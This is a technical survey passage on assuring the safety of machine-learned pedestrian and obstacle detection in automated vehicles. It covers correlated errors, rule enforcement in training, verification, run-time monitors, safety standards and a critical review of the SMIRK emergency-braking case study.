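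Errors can coincide even when neither detector influences the other. Take two detectors with the miss rates from the first table, 0.1% in daylight and 3% at night, and suppose their errors are independent within each condition. Each misses 0.158% of pedestrians on average, so multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same person 2.5 times in a million encounters. The correct figure is

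0.98 · 0.001² + 0.02 · 0.03² ≈ 19 in a million

This is nearly eight times as high, because both detectors perform poorly in the same encounters. Risk profiles therefore matter for redundancy too. A second detector that works well at night is more useful than one that has a better average but shares the first detector's weakness at night.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest making redundant components differ in the type of model or in the training data. In their example, several different types of model are trained on the same data and vote on whether an object is a pedestrian. If those data contain no wheelchair users at night, every model may make the same mistake. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* ranks the confusions by risk, then also combines several models by voting.

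*Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) starts from the same gap, that the safety targets for critical manoeuvres are considerably higher than the reliability of perception. It looks for ways to make the vehicle more resilient to misperception. Another option is to give the strictest target to a component that does not use machine learning. For example, engineers could assign the 10⁻⁹ target to a programmed lidar check for obstructions and the 10⁻⁴ target to a learned classifier. They would still have to show that the lidar check is reliable enough, and it would probably also stop the car for harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

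### From a system target to a score for the model

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions on a component for the vehicle to be safe. Meeting a sufficient condition supports the claim that the vehicle is safe, and failing a necessary one refutes it. If a detector meets the necessary conditions but none of the sufficient ones, its statistics do not establish whether the vehicle is safe.

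In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calculates a target for a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports and warns the pilots. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a permitted probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A failure analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

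The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection, so the requirement for a single image can be much less strict. Suppose confirmation requires six detections and the network misses a sign in 10% of images, with each miss independent of the others. The component then fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), which easily meets the target. But if one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, the failure rate is at least 10⁻³, five times the limit. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction between independent and repeated errors for cars. Position errors caused by rain may be independent from one image to the next, whereas those caused by a reflective surface will recur for as long as the surface is in view.

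Ordinary scores such as average precision do not distinguish between hazardous and harmless errors. Salay and colleagues therefore define a risk-aware metric for each combination of hazard and viewing condition. It is the share of test images with a specified hazardous error, such as a missed vehicle within 20 m. (Their printed formula has ∉ where this definition requires ∈, so it counts the images without the error.) Suppose detector A misses 40 of 1,000 vehicles and detector B misses 20, but two of A's misses and ten of B's are within 20 m. B finds more vehicles overall, but A makes a fifth as many hazardous errors.

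*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses this kind of measure to compare monitors meant to detect perception errors. It scores them on the hazard they remove, the hazard that remains, and how often they needlessly make perception unavailable. Two common types of classifier, a decision tree and a naive Bayes model, were no better than a random monitor at reducing hazard, and they raised so many false alarms that drivers would often have had to take over. The paper's own monitor, which uses human-readable fuzzy rules, prevented hazardous errors without this loss of availability. The comparison covers only one driving function, so it does not show that fuzzy rules are better in general.

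Risk-aware metrics also depend on the judgements made in the risk analysis. If the analysis treats a missed vehicle at 25 m as harmless, a detector can miss every vehicle at that distance without lowering its score. The 20 m limit may be right for a car turning left in a town but far too short on a country road, so developers have to recalculate it whenever the permitted speed changes.

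## How are partial specifications enforced in training, verification and operation?

A partial specification makes a vehicle safer only if developers build it into the data, the network or the surrounding software. Salay and Czarnecki name five points where developers can do this, and the constraint is much stronger at some than at others.

| Point | Example | Effect on the constraint |
|---|---|---|
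| Data | Compare labels with the rules, add artificial snow | Detects bad labels, encourages compliance |
| Choice of model | A network that must treat mirror images alike | Guarantees it |
| Training | A penalty for breaking a rule | Encourages it |
| Verification | A proof, or a set of tests | A proof guarantees it for the inputs covered, tests detect violations |
| Operation | A monitor, or rules that override the network | A monitor detects violations, overriding rules guarantee compliance |

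### Checking the labels

A computer can check every label in a data set against the rules before training starts. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents 243 logical rules for 22 videos filmed from an automated vehicle. Annotators had already marked road users and traffic lights, using 41 labels for agents, actions and locations. One proposed rule was that nothing can move towards and away from the vehicle at the same time. Some labels broke this rule because the annotators had made mistakes.

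Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped any rule that a label violated, rather than correct the label, so that their data set would stay compatible with the earlier version. The final 243 rules therefore cannot reveal any more errors in those labels. A safety team would do better to correct the labels. The researchers also left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians do not always do so.

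Adding artificial snow to the training images encourages the network to ignore snow, but it may still fail on the next snowy street.

### Building an invariance into the network

Salay and Czarnecki consider it most effective to choose a type of model that satisfies the constraint by construction. Suppose a pedestrian must remain a pedestrian when the image is mirrored. If f(I) is an ordinary network's score for image I, and m mirrors an image, developers can use the average

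F(I) = ½ · [f(I) + f(m(I))]

Mirroring an image twice restores it, so F(m(I)) averages the same two scores as F(I) and gives the same result. If the network scores the original image 0.9 and its mirror image 0.5, F gives both 0.7. This equality is guaranteed for every image, including those unlike any in the training data, but both scores may still be wrong.

An equivariant network applies the same idea inside its layers. For quarter turns, each layer applies every filter in four orientations. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then rotates the layer's outputs and reorders them predictably. A final step combines the four orientations, which makes the answer invariant. Taco Cohen and Max Welling generalised this design to other sets of discrete symmetries.

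The method works for changes that can be undone and combined, such as reflections and rotations. It does not work for snow, because the parts of the scene that snowflakes hide cannot be calculated from the image. Rotations by angles other than multiples of 90 degrees require estimating values between pixels, so the guarantee is only approximate for them. Developers must also be sure that the correct output stays the same after the change. Mirroring a traffic light with a left arrow produces a right arrow, so a network that treated the two as the same would be dangerous.

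### Semantic loss

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Developers can add a term that increases when the outputs are likely to break a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a term from a set of axioms. If the rule is α and the network gives label i the probability pᵢ, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

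L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} [ Π_{i on in x} pᵢ · Π_{i off in x} (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum is over every combination x of labels that satisfies the rule. It equals the probability that switching each label on or off at random, using the network's probabilities, produces one of these combinations.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three classes must apply, and the network gives pedestrian 0.7, cyclist 0.2 and vehicle 0.1.

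| Only this label on | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Vehicle | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

The valid outputs have a total probability of 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The remaining 0.418 belongs to outputs with no label or several. If the probabilities changed to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss would fall to about 0.04. The loss would fall just as far if the network assigned 0.98 to the wrong class, because the rule does not specify which class is correct. Developers therefore multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss.

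Since the semantic loss does not depend on the correct answer, developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with only 100 labels. Adding the exactly-one rule and the unlabelled images raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the labels, accuracy rose only from 99.34% to 99.36%. The method is therefore most useful for kinds of input with few labels.

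### Breaking and enforcing the rules in ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues used their 243 rules to test six networks that label road events in video. Most of the rules (214) forbid two labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another example, "A traffic light cannot turn left". The 41 labels can form about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which the rules permit about five million.

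When trained on the labels alone, all six networks broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and each sometimes reported a light as red and green at once. But many of the violations may have come from predictions with no labels. Such a prediction breaks exactly two rules, which require every box to have an agent and, unless the agent is a traffic light, a location. The average prediction also broke about two rules.

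Giunchiglia and colleagues then enforced the rules in the loss, in the output, or in both. The results below are for the network that scored highest without enforcement. Accuracy is measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, requiring a box overlap of 50%.

| Enforcement | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Rules in the loss | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
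| Output corrected with the fewest changes | 30.56 | None |
| Output corrected, unreliable labels first | 30.78 | None |
| Rules in the loss and output corrected | 31.81 | None |

Adding the penalty to the loss improved the network's accuracy but did not make its outputs satisfy the rules. The penalty used fuzzy logic, which gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, instead of Xu and colleagues' formula. In the version used for the table, "not both red and green" counts as fully true if the two probabilities add up to no more than 1. A network that gives each colour a probability of 0.45 therefore incurs no penalty, but it reports both colours if the reporting threshold is 0.4.

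Correcting a network's output guarantees that the output complies with the specification. A solver replaces each forbidden combination of labels with a permitted one, and this took about a millisecond at most. Making the fewest possible changes slightly reduced the accuracy of all six networks, but accuracy never fell when the solver was set to favor changing the labels that the network tended to get wrong.

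An output that satisfies the specification may still be wrong. If a light is red but the network scores green at 0.8 and red at 0.6, the solver may delete "red". This correction leaves the dangerous answer, "green", and removes the contradiction that could have alerted a monitor, so developers should at least record the contradiction.

Enforcement also increases training time and memory use. In *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which applied rules to a larger data set, enforcing them made training take about 2.75 times as long. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a more compact representation of the rules that cut memory use from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB.

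### Proofs about a trained network

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that training with constraints greatly increased how often a network satisfied them, but did not guarantee that it always would. The developers therefore aimed to verify the network after training.

A formal verifier checks whether any input in a stated set can make a network break a rule. One common method starts with a range of values for each pixel and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for "background", no image in the set can change the answer from "pedestrian" to "background". The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the gap tends to grow with each layer. If the ranges are too wide to prove the rule holds, the verifier may have to divide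 the set into smaller parts or stop without a result.

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the set of input changes it must cover. Suppose a network's pedestrian score is 2x₁ − 1.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, and the score is 0.2 above the threshold. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the score can fall by 0.35, so the proof fails. If a change in lighting shifts both pixels by the same amount, again up to 0.1, the score can fall by only 0.05, and the proof succeeds.

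Rotations need similar treatment. Turning an image by one degree moves a point 500 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels. This may put a white pixel where a black one was, so a small range of values for each pixel does not cover the change. The verifier has to treat the angle as the variable and calculate how each pixel can change over short intervals of that angle.

So far, such proofs have handled only small networks and small changes. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) used frames from the ROAD-R videos to check two six-layer networks, one for detecting objects and one for selecting actions, against the paper's own safety and common-sense rules. By comparison, the detectors that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested were based on a 50-layer network. The 2025 paper tested whether limited pixel changes, at five strengths, could make the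 small networks break rules they had satisfied on the original frames. Such a proof covers a change in lighting only if no pixel changes by more than the limit, and it does not cover rotations in general.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. They add that existing proofs cover only small sets of inputs. For example, a proof about images very similar to one photograph does not apply to a street that nobody has photographed.

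Testing scales better but only detects violations. Metamorphic tests detect violations of invariances. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tests rules written in structured English, such as that a learned driving component must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It learns to associate the words of the rule with features in the training data, so nobody has to define "vehicle" in pixels. However, a wrong association could produce a test image that does not match the rule.

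### Four ways to combine rules and a network

Salay and Czarnecki describe several designs for enforcing partial specifications while a vehicle is in operation. Suppose a child crouches in the lane to pick up a ball, making them 0.8 m tall, and the network classifies them as "not a pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.55. The available rules are the sufficient condition about a standing body and the 8-foot height limit.

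A run-time monitor intervenes only if an output conflicts with the partial specification. If the network misses a crouching child, the monitor does not intervene and the car drives on, because the specification permits either answer for a figure that is under 8 feet tall and not standing. The monitor may also brake needlessly when a correct answer breaks an imperfect rule. For example, it may stop the car because the network correctly decided that a life-size poster of a person was not a pedestrian.

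In a gated design, a program applies the rules first and passes only the undecided objects to the network. The child is undecided, so this design also outputs the network's wrong answer. The output always complies with the rules, so a monitor that checked the same rules would never detect a violation. The drawback is that the vehicle brakes for every poster or mannequin in the lane that meets the sufficient condition, even if the network would have recognised it as harmless.

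The simplex design uses the network's answer unless its confidence is low, in which case a more cautious rule takes over. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, this rule classifies every object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. If the network misclassifies a child with confidence below a threshold of 0.8, the rule overrides it and the car brakes. Suppose the car also encounters 1,000 harmless objects in its path, 900 of them under 8 feet tall. Using the rule for all of them would cause 900 false alarms, while the simplex design would cause 27 if the network had low confidence on 3% of the 900. But the rule would not take over if the network were 95% confident that the child was not a pedestrian.

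With a safety envelope, a separate program enforces a stricter requirement that engineers can specify, such as avoiding all obstacles. For example, a lidar program stops the car when it detects any object in the lane, even an empty cardboard box, regardless of the network's output or confidence.

### A programmed obstacle detector

Bansal and colleagues built a safety-envelope design. Apollo, an open-source driving system with a learned detector, drives the car, while Depth Clustering looks for obstacles in the lidar data. Working upwards, it calculates the slope between neighbouring points in each vertical column. Roads are fairly flat, so a change in slope of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

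Because the program follows a geometric rule, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at each distance. The proof assumes that:

- every laser beam returns from the first solid surface it meets;
- the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means 17 cm at 75 m for one lidar;
- at least one beam reaches the ground in front of the obstacle.

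The guaranteed detection distance determines the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and a minimum obstacle height of 0.75 m, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The corresponding D is about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. The crouching child is just above the minimum height. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it would not apply if the child ran into the lane.

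It also depends on the weather. By their rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With ranges of 10 m and 1 m, the formula gives speed limits of about 44 and 13 km/h. Fog may also reflect beams back too early, which would violate the proof's assumption about solid surfaces.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. This is good evidence for clear weather, but weaker than a test on 7,565 separate obstacles would be, since consecutive frames often show the same obstacle.

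They also simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle that they had deleted from Apollo's detections. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked fully from the start. In a separate run without deliberate faults, false detections caused some extra braking, with little effect on speed. The proof does not cover the steps that reduce false detections, so it sets no limit on needless braking.

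The safety layer also does nothing about planning errors. If Apollo detects a deer and still drives into it, the safety layer does not intervene, because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another car.

### How often monitors raise false alarms

Gentle braking for a false detection can add up to a large loss of speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that reported a non-existent object for 24 frames. Avoiding the object required braking at only 1.46 m/s² in each frame, but the total loss of speed was 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

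Monitors can reduce false alarms by ignoring brief signals. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for risky situations during 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. The monitor raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames, and smoothing its signal over time reduced this to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, that is about 176 frames in half an hour, though several may belong to the same alarm. Such smoothing can delay correct alarms.

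*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports how often a simulated emergency braking system missed collisions and how often it braked needlessly. When objects crossed the car's path, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%). It also braked in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking (1.12%). If one crossing in 10,000 would otherwise end in a collision, these rates imply about 147 needless stops for each useful one. Crossings in ordinary traffic may well be easier to judge than those in the trials, so the real ratio could be much lower.

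The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how much harm each alarm does. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated a break-even rate for monitors that make a robot reset its task when they raise an alarm. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but acting on its alarms did more harm than good because its false alarm rate was 7.25% and the break-even rate was 1.01%. For cars, the break-even rate is raised by the far greater harm of missing a pedestrian but lowered by how rarely such misses happen.

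### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A monitor that has to recognise objects itself may fail on the same objects as the network it checks. The simple height rule also fails when the detector misses a person completely, because there is no bounding box to measure.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with a monitor that compares the outputs of two learned detectors, one for camera images and one for lidar. In a car park, they put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera-based detector classified it as a truck, while the lidar-based one did not classify it as any kind of vehicle. The monitor reported the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two detectors, a majority vote could not identify which was wrong. If both detectors had missed a real person, the monitor would have found no disagreement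 to report.

Their other monitor checks for camera images unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture absent from the training data. After the system was retrained with the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Both demonstrations took place in the car park, and Aslam and colleagues reported no false alarm rates. They had also planned for the car to switch to a programmed detector, but had not yet validated the switch.

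*TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that looks for missed objects in the internal activations of a lidar detector. The monitor distinguished failures better with several consecutive frames than with one. But it depends on the same sensor and network as the detector, so if the laser beams never reached a person, the activations may contain no trace of that person. The paper presents the monitor as a lightweight warning signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

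A programmed lidar check does not depend on the learned detector's training data, and its task is easier because it does not have to tell a person from a litter bin. However, both can use the same lidar and be affected by the same weather, so, as with redundant sensors, multiplying their miss rates may understate how often both miss an object. Developers can measure this overlap by testing the check on objects that the detector misses.

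## What do safety standards ask for, and what has a worked set of requirements looked like?

Developers who have only partial requirements still have to persuade an assessor that their vehicle is safe enough to sell. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is of limited help because many of its methods need a specification to check against. Newer standards allow for gaps in requirements and call for developers to look for them, but leave each manufacturer to write its own requirements. One of the few complete published sets is for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator.

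### Standards that expect gaps

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera and its software may both work as designed and still miss a person in a dark coat. The standard lists two sources of such hazards, insufficient performance and an insufficient specification, so a missing requirement itself counts as a safety problem.

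*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. Developers write requirements, analyse the risks and look for the conditions that trigger each unacceptable risk. They test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for others. They add each new scenario to the known ones and may have to change the function and its requirements in response. They stop when they judge the remaining risk small enough, and each organisation has to work out for itself what evidence would support that judgement.

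UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including the limits of the ODD, the data for training and testing, and hazards that nobody has identified yet. It doesn't prescribe specific tests or set a pass mark. A developer can leave "pedestrian" undefined but must still argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

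ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. Until it appears, the 2018 edition stands, with its assumption that each layer of requirements refines the one above. For machine learning, ISO issued a separate document in 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, which developers use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard.)

### The data set life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

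Under ISO/PAS 8800, a data set has its own life cycle, which Abbaspour and colleagues draw as a V like the one for software.

| Phase | What developers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the data must contain, based on the safety requirements and the ODD |
| Design | Plan how to collect, generate and label the data |
| Implementation | Record, simulate, augment and label the data |
| Verification | Check the data against the requirements |
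| Validation | Check that the data serve their purpose in realistic scenarios |
| Maintenance | Watch for changes on the road and update the data |

Developers find further requirements by considering how the data could fall short of nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete data set covers the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, and has no gaps in its metadata. A data set with no night images is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night.

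Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test data. Developers violate it if they put neighbouring video frames into both sets, or take both sets from the same streets in the same weather. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test data overlap in location. When researchers separated the data by location, the scores of models that draw road maps from sensor data fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about how to design them became doubtful.

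The properties help developers find faults in a data set, but they do not include thresholds. To make "complete" measurable, a developer still has to choose the factors, which combinations of them to cover, and how many images each combination needs.

### What the law adds

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements would suit a pedestrian detector well, but the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply them directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 amend the type-approval laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. The data requirements can therefore apply to car manufacturers only through later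 vehicle legislation.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations are based on a safety case and a safety management system. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have that management system audited, show that their test environments are credible, monitor vehicles after sale and record safety-relevant data. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Engineers still have to derive a perception target from that driving standard, and the reported requirements include no minimum content for training data.

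The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM reports that this will take "roughly one month", but January fits better with the usual waiting period of about six months under the 1958 agreement. The rules do not cover assisted driving, so they would not apply to Tesla's supervised system or to an emergency brake like SMIRK.

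### AMLAS

Both UL 4600 and the UN rules depend on a good safety case. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of it that concerns a learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
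2. Turn them into requirements on the performance and robustness of the model.
3. Write data requirements and produce data that meet them.
4. Train the model and test it on internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and together the stages involve 34 documents. The arguments are diagrams that break a claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within the ODD, on the assumption that the system engineers chose the right requirements.

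SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS in setting data requirements and used four properties that Rob Ashmore and colleagues proposed. Data are relevant if they match the driving task and the ODD, and complete if they cover the whole input domain, including important combinations of features. They are balanced if each class and feature has a suitable share of the samples, and accurate if measurement and labelling errors do not distort them.

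### SMIRK's requirements

RISE, a Swedish research institute, developed SMIRK with several companies in a two-year project. A simulated radar detects an object ahead and computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is plausible. One of its rules is that pedestrians cannot float above the ground, which is a necessary condition of the kind Salay and Czarnecki proposed.

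The top requirement is that SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified one danger for each half of this sentence. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something harmless, which the driver cannot prevent. Borg and colleagues therefore gave the learned component two safety requirements:

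- it must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds;
- it must reject false detections caused by input that does not resemble the training data.

The performance requirements quantify these. Most of them specify a range of 80 m, which is consistent with the 78 m a car covers in four seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h.

- Within 80 m, the component must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
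- Within 50 m, it may miss at most 7%.
- Within 80 m, it may produce at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once.
- It must locate pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false positives. They checked that the accuracy target was achievable, but they did not calculate any error limit from an acceptable number of crashes. The 7% limit on misses applies to single images, so it can be much looser than a limit on missing a pedestrian altogether.

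Four robustness requirements apply within 50 m. The component must work in every situation the ODD allows, and it must identify pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. These invariances are described in words, without a formula or a stated limit. The first draft lacked the requirements on size and appearance. The team added them after a formal inspection in which reviewers read the document separately and then compared their findings.

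### SMIRK's data

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under the four headings. The following are typical:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevant | An image with a pedestrian in it shows only one |
| Complete | The data include pedestrians at all distances from 10 m to 100 m |
| Balanced | The samples ensure fairness with respect to gender and age |
| Accurate | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large |

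A matrix links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support. If engineers extend the ODD to include dusk, for example, the matrix helps them find which data requirements need to change.

The team generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each acted out 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. In another 100 scenarios, cones, cubes and other plain shapes crossed the road. The team based the mix of figures on fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, where 12% of the victims were children and young people, 57% were men and 31% were women. The corresponding shares in SMIRK's data are 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%. The team deliberately increased the share of women to reduce the risk of gender bias. Basing the mix on deaths rather than on the population is a simple form of input risk profile.

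They then divided the human figures between the data sets. The network trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data show a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, none of whom appear in the training data. This split prevents the kind of leakage that ISO/PAS 8800 warns about. It also leaves only three people in the 208,884 verification images, so there are far fewer independent samples than images.

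### Test results

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

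The first row understates the detector's performance, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The detector with the safety cage found 98% of the pedestrians within 80 m. The largest position error was 12.8 cm. In the system tests, the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, which is equivalent to about 19 images a second. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements.

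The last row of the table does not support that conclusion. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to have two or more misses, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The component's result of 2.3% therefore passes the test without meeting the requirement. One of the two limits may be a misprint, and an assessor would have to find out which limit is correct before accepting the claim.

The safety cage removed most of the false positives, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Nearly all the extra misses were of one figure, the construction worker, who is the only man in the verification data. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600. He appears within 50 m in about 29,000 images, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit that it easily met on average. Borg and colleagues looked separately at children, whom they considered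 the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 m.

The worker's clothes are a likely cause, since the safety cage was trained only on people in casual and business clothes. If so, the requirement that the component reject anything unlike its training data conflicts with the requirement that it identify pedestrians whatever they look like. The conflict could be serious in operation because SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once. However, SMIRK braked for the worker in all four system tests that included him.

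Those system tests varied six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, distance and direction, giving 2,430 possible combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 scenarios and report that they cover every pair of values. However, full coverage would need at least 30 scenarios, because six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list covers 21 of those 30 pairs.

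SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at almost full speed. The test still counts as a pass because the top requirement is only to start braking, not to avoid a collision. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape in the 13 scenarios that included one.

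### Restrictions on the safety claim

The claim that SMIRK's learned component is safe holds only within a very small ODD:

- a single-lane country road with clear markings, green fields around it and no other traffic;
- clear weather in daytime, with the sun overhead and the headlights off;
- at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
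- a car speed of at most 70 km/h.

The requirements exclude anyone sitting or lying in the road. They nominally cover partly hidden people, but the tests count a person as hidden only when the edge of the image cuts them off. In those images, the detector alone found 84% of pedestrians, compared with 78% with the safety cage.

Borg and colleagues list further limits. The simulated scenes contain only what someone put there, so the data include very few of the things that a detector might mistake for a person on a real road. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the plain shapes share another. The check for unfamiliar images was so unreliable at short range that the team switched it off within 10 m. They also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

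The safety case was large even for this small ODD. Legal concerns may explain why few others are public. The companies in this project were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and legal discussions can stall such projects completely. The team therefore removed most of the information about who had contributed what.

### Deriving a target from a failure rate

SMIRK's targets came largely from earlier publications. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a failure rate for the whole vehicle. Its example is a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h), using a learned component to find the lane markings in the camera image.

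| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The probability of leaving the safe drivable area is below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The probability that the lateral position is wrong by more than 0.66 m for over 143 consecutive frames is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

The lane is 3.7 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so a centred car has 0.95 m on each side. An error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m of that clearance.

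Shahbeigi and colleagues add a component level between the perception and model levels, with a template for the component's requirements. An ordinary requirement might be that the detector must output the positions of lane markings when they are visible. A requirement that follows the template also includes a measurable quantity, a limit, the number of frames, a probability of failure and a level of confidence.

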